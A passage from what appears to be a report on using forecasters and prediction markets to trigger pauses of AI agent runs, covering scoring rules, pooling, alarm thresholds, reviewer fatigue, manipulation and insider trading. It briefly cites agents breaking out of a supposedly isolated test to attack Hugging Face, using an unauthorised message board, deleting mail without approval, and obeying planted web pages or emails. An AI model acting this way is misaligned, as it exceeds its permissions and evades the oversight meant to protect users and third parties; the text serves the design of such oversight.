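Forecasters can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose one person's forecast determines whether a run is paused, and she thinks the risk is 20%. If she reports 20%, the run continues and her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she reports 30%, the run stops and she scores 0.3² = 0.09 for certain. Lower scores are better, so the scoring rule rewards her for stopping work that she considers fairly safe.

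#### Forecasts that count only if nobody intervenes

The simplest remedy is to ask what will happen if nobody pauses the run. If somebody does pause it, the operator voids the question and returns any stakes, so observers no longer lose points for a successful warning.

If every forecast above 30% leads to a pause, the operator never scores the forecasts it acts on. Observers then earn no credit for correct warnings, and they could forecast a 99% chance of anything without ever being proved wrong.

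The condition also changes what a forecast measures. Suppose 40 out of 100 similar runs would end in an incident if left alone. Reviewers look at all 100 and pause 30 of those 40, along with 10 of the 60 harmless ones. Of the 60 runs that continue, 10 go wrong, so the correct forecast for a run that nobody pauses is about 17%, even though the risk without any reviewers is 40%. An operator who read the 17% as the risk of leaving agents alone would badly underestimate that risk.

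#### Letting a few runs continue

*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues, 2011) addresses a related problem. In a decision market, someone uses forecasts of each possible action's results to choose which action to take, so nobody sees the results of the other actions. The paper's solution is to give every action some chance of being chosen, and to divide each score by the probability of choosing the action taken.

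An operator could adapt this by letting a random 5% of flagged runs continue in a sealed copy, where the agent can't affect real mail or people. The operator would multiply the scores from those runs by 20 and ignore the other 95%. The expected score is then 0.05 × 20 × *S* = *S*, where *S* is the score the forecaster would expect if every run continued.

The multiplier removes the reward for exaggeration. If the observer who believes the risk is 20% says 30%, her expected score in a run that continues is 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.17. Without the multiplier, the 5% chance of being scored would shrink this to 0.0085, far better than the 0.16 she expects from honesty. The multiplier brings it back to 0.17, so she does better by saying 20%. The colleague who says 0% about a run with a 40% risk now expects a score of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 he would expect from saying 40%.

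Letting only a few flagged runs continue makes the scores noisier. If all runs continued, the honest forecaster's lead over that colleague would reach twice its standard error after about 24 runs with a 40% risk. If only 5% continued, this would take about 560 flagged runs. Payments would also vary widely, because each continued run counts 20 times.

The copy may be harder to get right than the arithmetic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that was supposed to be isolated, so an operator shouldn't assume that a copy meant to be isolated really is. An agent may also notice that nobody answers its emails and behave differently. Jia and colleagues used simulated tools that return plausible results, which shows that such copies are feasible for tasks of a few turns, but a run that depends on live websites and other people would be much harder to imitate. The runs also have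 to be chosen at random, because the weights will be wrong if staff leave out the most alarming ones.

#### Asking an auditor

An operator who can't build a copy could have someone examine the paused run and decide whether the alarm was justified. This works for any well-recorded run and gives an answer within days.

An auditor who has to say what would have happened is only making another forecast. The people who watched security footage from Nottingham faced the same task and raised many false alarms. An auditor who knows that an alarm sounded may be even more inclined to see danger.

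It is safer to ask the auditor about something that had already happened when the run stopped. For the inbox agent, the question could be whether it had written a command to delete mail without the user's approval. For OpenAI's hacking test, it could have been whether agents were using an unauthorised message board. The operator should mix paused runs with others cut off at a similar point, and hide the forecasts and alarms from the auditor. But some observers will warn before even the early breach, and if the operator acts at once, the auditor will find nothing and the original problem will return.

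#### Scoring forecasters against one another

The last approach, reciprocal scoring, doesn't need outcomes. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021. Two separate groups answer the same question, and each person tries to predict the other group's median. If that median is 35%, an observer who predicted 40% scores (0.40 − 0.35)² = 0.0025 and one who predicted 0% scores 0.1225, where lower is better. The idea is that when people can't communicate, the truth is the easiest answer for them to agree on.

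Self-resolving markets, which Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen described in 2023, use a similar principle. Forecasters take turns and can see the earlier forecasts. The market may close at random after each turn, and it then scores the earlier forecasts against the last one instead of the outcome. This should reward honesty if later forecasters know more than earlier ones.

Both methods produce a score immediately, whether or not anyone paused the run. Neither distinguishes a well-informed consensus from a shared mistake. If everyone trusts a reassuring summary and says 2%, everyone gets a perfect score. If only one observer spots a defect and says 90% when the other group's median is 5%, that observer scores 0.72, and would have scored much better by keeping quiet about the defect. Such scoring would penalise people like the few who caught the hardest defect in Dissanayake and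 colleagues' programming experiment.

Random continuation is the best choice for an operator who has a convincing sealed copy, because it is the only method here that compares a forecast about a flagged run with what the agent goes on to do. Without one, audits of early breaches are the better choice. Scoring against other forecasters can help when there is no breach to find, as long as most of each person's score comes from runs with a real outcome.

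## Combining forecasts and setting the alarm

Once observers have a question that someone can settle, the operator must combine their answers into one number and choose the level at which to stop an agent. Observers can either trade in a market or state probabilities, which the operator then pools. The two methods have been about equally accurate in tests on world events, but pooling is probably better for short runs and rare incidents.

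### Markets against pools

Prediction markets earned their reputation for accuracy by beating opinion polls. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. This doesn't show that a market would beat a pool of forecasts, because people in a forecast pool predict what will happen, whereas poll respondents only say how they will vote.

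In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events, either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities that were then pooled. Market prices were more accurate than the pool's simple average. However, pools of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then adjusted the result for systematic error. The pools' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

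That market used an order book, where nobody can trade until someone else takes the other side. The alternative, an automated market maker, is always available to buy or sell. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested both with over 1,300 people and 147 questions. The automated market was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.211 against 0.245 for the order book. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so its values are twice those on the scale used in earlier sections.) The order book did worst soon after a question opened and on questions with fewer than 100 traders, although the link with the number of traders was weak. A contract on one agent's run would probably attract only a handful of traders, so an automated market maker is the better choice for an operator who wants a market.

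The researchers then compared automated markets with team pools on 136 questions. They ran each with an ordinary crowd and with a smaller group of "superforecasters", most of whom had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season:

| | Market | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd (404 traders, 430 in the pool) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 traders, 139 in the pool) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Chance could easily explain the gap between markets and pools, but not the gap between superforecasters and the ordinary crowd. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' answers scored 0.166, better than the ordinary crowd with the best formula. Two teams of superforecasters, about 26 people, scored 0.176. The superforecasters weren't randomly assigned to the market or the pool, and questions typically stayed open for about 82 days, so markets and pools may not perform equally well on a run that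 lasts 20 minutes.

If choosing the right people matters most, the operator needs a reliable way to find them. Ordinary forecasters' rankings correlated from one season to the next at 0.38 in pools, but only 0.20 in markets. One large bet can account for much of a trader's profit, so a market ranking depends more on luck. This matters less at the very top, where people who qualified through markets later did as well as those who qualified through pools.

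Some evidence favours markets. In the pooled replication forecasts mentioned earlier, markets were right more often than surveys. *Predicting replicability* (2021) also found that market prices were more extreme and, on average, closer to the outcomes. But it measured closeness by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes a study has a 70% chance of replicating expects a difference of 0.42 if she forecasts 70%, but only 0.30 if she forecasts 100%. The surveys might have done better with the adjustments that helped the geopolitical pools.

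An operator can also combine market prices with stated probabilities. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people trade and state probabilities. Combining the two was significantly more accurate than using market prices alone. Asking traders for a probability with each trade takes a few seconds and seems to reveal information that the price doesn't reflect.

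### Money, points and prizes

Forecasters don't need to risk their own money. The markets that Atanasov and colleagues studied gave each trader $10,000 in play money. Participants in both markets and pools received a gift certificate, worth $250 in most seasons, if they made at least 25 forecasts. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard and perhaps an invitation to join the superforecasters. *From prediction markets to interpretable collective intelligence* (2022) cites studies that found, with some reservations, that final prices were well calibrated in both real-money and play-money markets. However, while people may forecast elections for fun, few would read an agent's log for hours without pay.

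A single prize for the best forecaster is a bad way to pay observers because it can reward them for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose ten observers all believe that a run has a 20% chance of an incident. If they all say 20% and the operator breaks the tie at random, each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them says 0% instead, she wins whenever there is no incident, which is 80% of the time. Paying each observer according to her own average score over many runs is better.

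Real-money markets are also legally risky in the United States. In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, the federal futures regulator (CFTC) took the position that markets selling event contracts to the public must register with it. It also said it may ban contracts on unlawful activity, which could include a bet on whether an agent will break into a computer. The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December. The final rule permits most sports contracts and takes effect 60 days after official publication, according to *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026).

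Courts have not settled whether state gambling laws also apply. In November, three federal appeals courts were split two to one, with three petitions before the Supreme Court (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). The Third Circuit had sided with Kalshi in April (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*), while the other two had sided with the states. Utah had also charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies. These disputes are about selling contracts, which an operator avoids by paying observers for accurate forecasts, but the operator should still take legal advice.

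### Combining the answers in a pool

A plain average weights an hour-old forecast the same as a minute-old one, and a careless observer the same as a careful one. Atanasov and colleagues corrected both problems using results from earlier seasons. For the ordinary teams, their formula used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question. It gave the person with the best record about 16 times the weight of a typical forecaster. An operator with only a few finished runs can't estimate such weights reliably and should start with much more equal ones.

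The formula then pushed the average away from 50%:

pushed forecast = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

Here *p* is the weighted average and *a* sets the strength of the push. When *a* is 1, the average stays the same. The researchers used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters.

To see why a push can help, suppose that 1% of runs end in an incident and that two observers have each noticed a different warning sign. Each sign multiplies the odds of an incident by ten, so each observer says about 9%. If the signs are independent, someone who had seen both would multiply the odds by 100 and say about 50%. Averaging the two forecasts still gives 9%, because it doesn't combine the observers' evidence. If both observers had noticed the same sign, 9% would be right.

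In this example, the forecast should move up, away from the base rate of 1%, rather than down, away from 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best way to combine them, and that the average should be moved away from the "marginal mean", which for a yes-or-no event is the base rate. Using 50% as the reference worked on geopolitical questions but could be a serious mistake for rare incidents.

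The five observers of the email agent, who said 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 40%, show how much each step matters. Suppose the 5% is out of date, the person who said 40% has the best record and the base rate is 1%:

| Step | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Average all five | 16% |
| Drop the out-of-date 5% | 19% |
| Give the best forecaster four times the weight | 28% |
| Then push away from 50%, with *a* = 1.32 | 22% |
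| Or push away from the 1% base rate by the same factor | 55% |

The last row multiplies the forecast's distance from the base rate by 1.32. This distance is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event will happen divided by the chance that it won't. The 55% forecast makes sense only if the observers noticed different things. If they all read the same lines of the log, the operator should leave the forecast at 28%. The operator can find the right multiplier by trying several values on finished runs.

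The operator must also decide whether to average the probabilities or their log-odds. Atanasov and colleagues found almost no difference on their questions, with scores of 0.156 and 0.157, but the choice matters when one observer disagrees strongly with the rest. Suppose 99 observers say 0.1% and one says 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.6%, six times what the 99 observers said, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.11%.

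Averaging log-odds prevents a false alarm when the lone observer is careless, but it also hides her warning when she is the only one who has spotted the problem. An operator that uses this method therefore needs the separate reporting channel described earlier. It should also set a minimum forecast, such as 0.01%, because a single answer of 0% would otherwise make the combined forecast zero.

### How an automated market sets its price

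The economist Robin Hanson designed the usual rule for an automated market maker, called the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program keeps track of a single quantity:

*C* = *b* ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

In this formula, *y* and *n* are the numbers of Yes and No contracts that traders have bought, and the sponsor chooses *b*. Each contract pays $1 if it turns out to be right. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase increases *C*. The price of the next Yes contract, which is also the market's forecast, is *e*^(*y*/*b*) divided by the sum in the brackets.

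Suppose the sponsor sets *b* at $100 and opens the market at 2%. An observer has seen the agent write a suspicious command and wants to raise the price to 20%:

- **Start.** The sponsor sets the opening counts so that the Yes term in the brackets is 1 and the No term is 49. The price is 1/50, or 2%.
- **Purchase.** For a price of 20%, the Yes term has to rise to 12.25, because 12.25/61.25 is 0.2. That takes 100 × ln 12.25, or about 250.55 contracts.
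- **Cost.** She pays 100 × ln(61.25/50), which is $20.29.
- **Result.** If the incident happens, she receives $250.55. Otherwise she loses her $20.29.

If the chance really is 20%, she can expect a profit of about $30. (The same $20.29 is all that a manipulator would have to spend to push the price that far.)

The sponsor covers the traders' winnings, but it can lose at most 100 × ln 50, or about $391, if traders push the price almost to 100% and the incident happens. If no incident happens, it can lose at most about $2. When the true rate is 2% and traders always work out the answer before the end, the sponsor loses an average of $9.80 a run. Doubling *b* doubles all these amounts, so it makes a good warning more profitable and the price harder to move.

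### Why rare events stay overpriced

Correcting a price that is too high pays much less. Suppose the market price is 2% and a trader knows that the true risk is 0.5%. To bring the price down to 0.5%, she has to buy about 140 No contracts for $138.63. If there is no incident, she gains $1.52, but in one run out of 200, on average, there is an incident and she loses her whole stake. Her expected profit is about 82 cents.

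On a contract that lasts for months, the trader could do better by leaving her money in a bank. At 4% interest, $139 earns 82 cents in about 54 days. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* considers paying interest on traders' positions, which would make up for the lost bank interest. Paying interest wouldn't help much on a 20-minute run, where she mainly gives up her time. If she values her time at $30 an hour, 82 cents pays for less than two minutes of reading.

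A pool doesn't tie up anyone's money, but it gives people just as little reason as a market does to get small probabilities right. Suppose an operator pays each observer $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. An observer who believes the probability for this run is 0.5% raises her expected pay by only about 2 cents if she reports that instead of 2%. The simplest remedy in a market is to set the opening price at the best estimate of the base rate, so that nobody has to correct it before anything has happened. In a pool, the operator can adjust the forecasts afterwards.

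The evidence on the accuracy of low prices is indirect. Atanasov and colleagues found that the superforecasters' market was too cautious. Pushing its prices away from 50% with *a* = 1.32 improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161. The same adjustment turns a price of 2% into 0.6%, which fits the idea that markets overprice rare events. But the improvement is an average over 136 geopolitical questions at all price levels, so it doesn't show how often events priced at 2% happened.

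Good overall calibration wouldn't show that a market prices rare events accurately either. If a market priced every event with a true chance of 0.5% at 2%, the mistake would add only 0.00045 to its score on the researchers' scale. They measured calibration errors of 0.011 and 0.021 in their two automated markets, so a fourfold overestimate of rare events could go unnoticed.

To test low prices directly, an operator can count incidents over many runs, as with the rate questions described earlier.

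### From a probability to a pause

An accurate forecast helps only if someone has decided how to act on it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because they can't learn from a probability what difference their actions would make. The paper is about the arrival of advanced AI, but the operator of a single agent run also needs to know the drawbacks of a pause and how much harm it would prevent.

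An operator should pause a run when *p*, the probability of an incident, is greater than *K*/*L*, where *K* is the cost of a pause and *L* is the loss that a pause would avert. Above that threshold, letting the run continue costs more on average (*pL*) than pausing it (*K*). If a pause costs $200 in lost work and reviewer time, and would avert the full $50,000 cost of an incident, the threshold is 200/50,000, or 0.4%. If the alarm usually comes after half the damage is done, a pause averts only $25,000 and the threshold rises to 0.8%.

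These thresholds are far below the 15% or 20% that might seem alarming, so a market that overprices rare events can trigger many needless pauses. If prices rarely fall below 2%, nearly every run will exceed a 0.4% threshold. Pausing 10,000 runs would cost $2 million and, if ten of them would have ended in an incident, save at most $500,000.

The operator should treat the crowd's forecast as a score, not a probability, until finished runs show how often incidents occur at each forecast level. If incidents occur in 0.4% of the runs that the market prices at about 3%, an operator who wants an alarm at a 0.4% risk should set it to go off at a market price of about 3%.

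Now suppose a working alarm with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Over 10,000 runs with ten incidents, it catches seven of them and also stops about 200 harmless runs. Only 3.4% of its 207 alarms are right, but it still pays. The pauses cost about $41,000 and avert $350,000 of damage. This is how the result depends on the base rate:

| Incidents in 10,000 runs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Damage averted minus cost of pauses |
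|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 198 | 26% | $3,446,000 |
| 10 | 7 | 200 | 3.4% | $309,000 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 200 | 0.3% | −$5,000 |

The same alarm is no longer worth using when fewer than about one run in 8,700 would end in an incident. An operator who expects agents to become safer should therefore recalculate the threshold regularly.

These figures leave out the observers' pay. With ten incidents, the benefit is about $31 a run. Five observers at $30 an hour could each spend about 12 minutes on a run before their pay used up that benefit. Having five people watch every 22-minute run in full would cost $55 a run, so the operator would have to use fewer people or watch only the riskier tasks.

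A more sensitive alarm catches more incidents, but it can easily cost more than it saves. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold so that the alarm catches nine of the ten incidents and stops 10% of harmless runs. This adds about 800 alarms, of which only two (0.25%) are right. Those two catches avert $100,000, but the extra pauses cost $160,000. The loss is easy to miss because about 0.9% of all alarms are still right, which is above the 0.4% break-even rate. The operator should therefore judge a lower threshold by the alarms it adds, not by the average across all alarms.

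### When reviewers get tired

The calculation so far assumes that the person who receives an alarm always decides correctly whether to stop the paused run for good or let it continue. But a reviewer who has seen about 29 false alarms for every real one may start letting every run continue.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this problem with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or deploying software. An automated guard scored each action's risk and sent actions above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. Each review after that reduced the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

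| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two thirds of it. Turan also calculated the best policy for a reviewer who never tires, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, and found that it was to send almost everything. An operator who weighs only the disruption of a pause against the harm of an incident could choose the same policy and exhaust the reviewers.

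Turan assumed a rate of fatigue for the simulation rather than measuring how quickly real people tire, and the result follows almost entirely from that assumption. The set of actions was also unusual because two thirds of them were dangerous, whereas only one in 30 of the 207 alarms in the invented case is real. Reviewers might do worse in the invented case because they learn to expect a false alarm, or better because most harmless runs are easy to recognise.

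As a rough estimate under Turan's assumptions, if one reviewer with a capacity of 25 had to handle all 207 alarms in a day, the average chance of catching a real incident would be about 37%. The reviewer would stop two or three of the seven dangerous runs. If the same alarms were spread over nine days and the reviewer started fresh each morning, they would stay within the reviewer's capacity, and the reviewer would catch all seven.

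An operator should therefore work out how many alarms its reviewers can handle in a shift and raise the threshold if the system raises more than that. If paused runs can wait, reviewers should begin with the highest forecasts rather than the oldest alarms. The operator can also slip in a few old runs with known incidents to see whether reviewers still catch them at the end of a shift.

### Alarms on the level or the change

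The alarms described so far go off when a forecast reaches a certain level. An operator could instead respond to a sharp change, such as the odds of an incident quadrupling within ten minutes.

This rule's main advantage is that a constant bias cancels out. If observers always put the odds four times too high, their forecasts will still quadruple when the true odds quadruple. If a market were stuck at 2%, an alarm with a threshold below 2% would go off constantly, but an alarm triggered by changes in the forecast would stay quiet until traders learned something new.

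However, such an alarm misses a run that is dangerous from the first minute, because the forecast starts high and stays there. It also misses slow drift, such as odds that grow by 10% every hour and so rise almost tenfold in a day. Comparing each forecast with the first one of the run, as well as with the one ten minutes earlier, would catch slow drift.

The risk per hour can also rise while the forecast stays the same. Suppose a ten-hour run starts with a 2% risk, spread evenly over time. If nothing has gone wrong after five hours, the forecast should have fallen to about 1%. If it is still 2%, observers now think each remaining hour is twice as risky as they first thought. The operator can spot this by dividing the forecast by the hours left.

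Sudden price jumps are common in small markets. In the example above, a single purchase of $20.29 raised the price from 2% to 20%, so any trader could set off an alarm based on price changes. If everyone in a pool of 20 people says 2% and one person switches to 20%, the average rises only to 2.9%.

An operator can check whether a crowd overreacts by counting how often its price reaches a given level, such as 20%. If the price is calibrated, one in five of the runs that reach 20% will end in an incident. So if only 2% of all runs end in an incident, the price can't reach 20% in more than one run in ten. If it does so more often, traders are raising the price too readily, and the operator should require a larger jump before raising the alarm or wait to see whether the jump lasts.

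Waiting to see whether a jump lasts reduces lead time, though. Summer Yue went from asking her agent what was going on to ordering it to stop in three minutes, so a rule that required a jump to last five minutes would have been too slow. For fast runs, it is better to alert a reviewer as soon as the forecast jumps and to pause the agent automatically only if the forecast is above the threshold. When an incident unfolds over several days, as the Hugging Face attack did, an operator would have time to wait an hour for a second group of observers to confirm the jump.

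## Guarding against manipulation

Once a forecast can pause an agent, some people will want to manipulate the forecast. The agent's owner may want to keep it running, a rival may want it stopped, and a trader may just want to make money. Most evidence on how they might do this comes from laboratory markets and from betting sites about politics, war and the weather, so applying it to agents is an inference.

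### Pushing the price

In a laboratory experiment that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, half of the traders earned more when the price was higher. They tried to push it up, but the market was as accurate as one without such traders, because the other traders changed the prices at which they would trade.

In a later experiment that came closer to the operator's position, *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008), people who could see only the prices forecast what an asset was worth. Some traders had a stake in those forecasts and tried to mislead the forecasters, but there was no sign that the forecasts got worse. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, offer a theoretical reason. Anyone who knows better can profit from someone who trades at the wrong price, so informed people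 have more reason to take part.

Prices on a real site recovered much less well. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, picked 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site, and assigned each at random to one of three groups. They bought enough contracts to raise the price by five percentage points in the first group, lowered it by five in the second and left the third alone. The gap between the first two groups shrank slowly:

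| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Busier markets recovered faster. In markets with more traders than the median, prices moved a third of the way back within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Prices also recovered faster when the same question was on Metaculus, where traders could find a second estimate (47% against 23%, though this difference could be due to chance). The researchers then repeated the experiment in 110 markets using a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved those prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72, and a gap remained six days later.

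These results conflict less than they seem to. Laboratory traders had their own evidence about the asset's value, so they could recognise a strange price. Manifold users had no sign that the researchers' trades were meaningless, and may have assumed that the buyer knew something. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a price recovers about 40% of the way when 11 traders stick to their own opinions, and not at all when everyone adopts the market price as their opinion.

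The experiments also measured different things. If a price was right to begin with, manipulation that leaves it 3.75 percentage points off adds only 0.0014 to its expected Brier score, which would be hard to detect in a small test of accuracy. But the same shift would raise a price from 2% to almost 6%, which could be enough to set off an alarm.

A market on one agent's run would probably resemble the quieter Manifold markets, with few traders and no second estimate to compare the price with. It might be even easier to manipulate than those markets, since Rasooly and Rozzi left out any with fewer than ten traders. A price that takes several days to recover would also be wrong for the whole of a 20-minute run.

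#### What a push costs

In the automated market described earlier, with *b* set at $100, the cost of a push depends on its direction and size:

| Push | Most the manipulator can lose | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of 2%, price raised to 20% | $20.29 | $15.28 |
| True risk of 20%, price lowered to 2% | $230.26 | $29.82 |
| True risk of 20%, price lowered to 15% | $28.77 | $0.90 |

Triggering a false alarm is cheap. Suppressing a real one takes far more cash up front, because the manipulator has to buy about 251 No contracts at an average of 92 cents each. But in four runs out of five there is no incident, and she gets that money back with a profit of $20.29. If the alarm threshold is 15%, she only has to push the price just below that instead of all the way to 2%, which costs her less than a dollar on average.

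A trader with a stake in the decision may accept a loss in the market to influence it, a problem Chen, Gao and colleagues study in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. Whether an agent's owner would gain from doing this depends on who pays for the damage. In the earlier example, a pause cost $200 and an incident $50,000. An owner who would have to pay for the incident has no reason to hide a 20% risk, which costs her $10,000 on average. If other people bear the damage, she can avoid the $200 pause by spending about $30 to push the price down. Another trader might push it back up, but she could push it down six times for less than the cost of a pause.

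A larger *b* gives little protection. With *b* at $1,000, the big push would cost the owner about $300 on average, but the small one would still cost only $9. The sponsor's average loss would rise to $98 a run, about three times the $31 that the alarm was worth in the earlier example.

Attackers can also use false alarms to wear reviewers out. If a reviewer starts to tire after 25 alarms, as in one version of Turan's simulation, an attacker could trigger that many for about $380. A real incident would then be more likely to get past the reviewer.

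#### Limits and latches

A limit on how much each person can spend on one run works better than a larger *b*. With a limit of $5, a single trader can only raise the price from 2% to 6.8%, so it takes five people to reach 20%. The limit does little harm to honest observers, since someone who rightly believes the risk is 20% still expects to make about $20 instead of $30.

The operator can stop an owner from silencing an alarm by making it latch. Once the price crosses the threshold, the alarm stays on until a reviewer has looked at the run, even if the price falls back. The owner would have to hold the price down from the start, before she knew whether there was anything to hide. The drawback is that a brief false alarm also stays on until it is reviewed, which is another reason to limit how much each person can spend.

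The operator also has to convince reviewers that these defences work. In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), people acting as managers relied too little on prices when the market had manipulators. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. It should help to show reviewers the rules on who may trade, the spending limits and how often past alarms were right.

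### Causing the incident

A trader who can cause an incident doesn't need to be good at forecasting. If the market opens at 2% and *b* is $100, a trader who is certain that an incident will happen can win up to $391. Betting sites already raise this concern in other areas. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports experts' warnings that such bets could lead to disaster.

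Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled employees who bet on a project that they can also help or hinder. Each employee chooses how much to bet and how far to shift the log-odds of the event. Their result simplifies to

*c*′(*m*) = (*π* − *p*) / *A*

Here *m* is the amount of interference, *c*′(*m*) is the cost of slightly more of it, *π* is the employee's probability for the event, *p* is the price, and *A* measures how much she dislikes risk. She interferes up to the point where *c*′(*m*) equals the right-hand side. She leaves the project alone only if her probability equals the price, because then she has no bet.

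One might hope that people on opposite sides would cancel each other out, but usually they don't. Imagine two equally cautious traders who put the chance of an incident at 10% and 1%. In the model, the price settles at about 3.2%. The first trader is 6.8 points away from it and the second only 2.2, so the first has three times as strong an incentive to interfere. With two such traders, the side betting on the event pushes harder whenever the price is below 50%. A market on rare incidents would therefore tend to make them more common if its traders could affect the agent. (This is a theoretical result, and Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure how much interference happens in practice.)

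#### Paying people not to interfere

An operator could try to design payments that give nobody a reason to cause harm. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such a payment scheme "principal-aligned". They identify every scoring rule with this property and show that, in the worst case, the operator has to pay roughly *n* times as much as under an ordinary scheme, where *n* is the number of forecasters.

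Suppose an observer earns $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. If she thinks the risk of an incident is 2% and forecasts 2%, she expects to earn $98.04. If she causes the incident and forecasts 100%, she earns $100, so sabotage gains her $1.96. A $2 bonus for every run without an incident would cancel that gain.

If the risk already looks like 30%, the bonus has to be $30. The operator can't know in advance how risky each run will look, so only a $100 bonus covers every case. The operator has to offer it to everyone who can interfere, so the total cost grows with the number of observers.

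It is much cheaper to make it impossible for observers to influence the agent. They can then profit from an incident only by predicting it, so ordinary payments are safe. This is the main reason for keeping observers away from the agent.

#### How influence leaks back

An observer who can't message an agent directly may still be able to write something that it will read. If the agent browses the web, she can put instructions on a page it is likely to visit, similar to the malicious posts on Moltbook. If it handles email, she can send it an email, as viewers of the AI Village occasionally do.

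Operators can make this harder in several ways:

- **Hide the address.** Observers don't need to know the agent's email address, or which sites it is about to visit.
- **Log everything that comes in.** After an incident, the judges can then check whether a message or web page set it off and who wrote it.
- **Hold the winnings.** A delay of a few weeks gives the judges time to look. If they trace the trigger to an observer, she gets nothing. The incident should still go into the operator's records, because an agent that obeys a stranger's web page is dangerous whoever wrote the page.
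- **Keep the stakes low.** An observer in a pool who earns at most $3 a run, on the same formula, gains only 6 cents by turning a 2% risk into a certainty.

The last measure is a reason to prefer pools to markets. A pool pays an observer at most a small amount for any one run, while the largest profits in a market go to whoever buys a cheap contract just before an unlikely event.

### Inside knowledge

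In 2026 several people were accused of betting on Polymarket with information from their jobs. A US soldier faces charges of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts predicting the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). The soldier is accused of using classified information and is due to stand trial in New York (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026). A Google employee who allegedly used company data faces insider trading charges (Hively, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, 2026). An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

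According to Fortune (2026), Polymarket's guidelines forbid trades on nonpublic information or on anything that would affect the outcome. The case for banning insiders is less clear in a warning system, because an insider's bet is also a warning. In late June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using a message board. If a staff member had bet on a break-in, the price might have alerted outsiders two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

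Operators still have good reasons to ban insiders. An engineer who can bet on an incident has a reason to keep quiet about a fault until she has bought her contracts, and then to leave it unfixed. Outsiders who keep losing to people with better information may also stop trading, and the operator then loses the crowd it wanted. A reviewer who sees the price jump to 20% can infer that somebody is worried, but not which command to look for.

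It can also be hard to tell an insider from a lucky guesser. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) describes a review of only a handful of small bets. A long record is easier to judge. CNN found evidence that one Polymarket trader made nearly $1 million over two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action. An operator could watch for accounts with similar records and treat their next trade as a reason to inspect the agent's run.

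Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the recent charges suggest that investigators can trace some of these bets. But catching the trader months later doesn't help the people the incident harmed.

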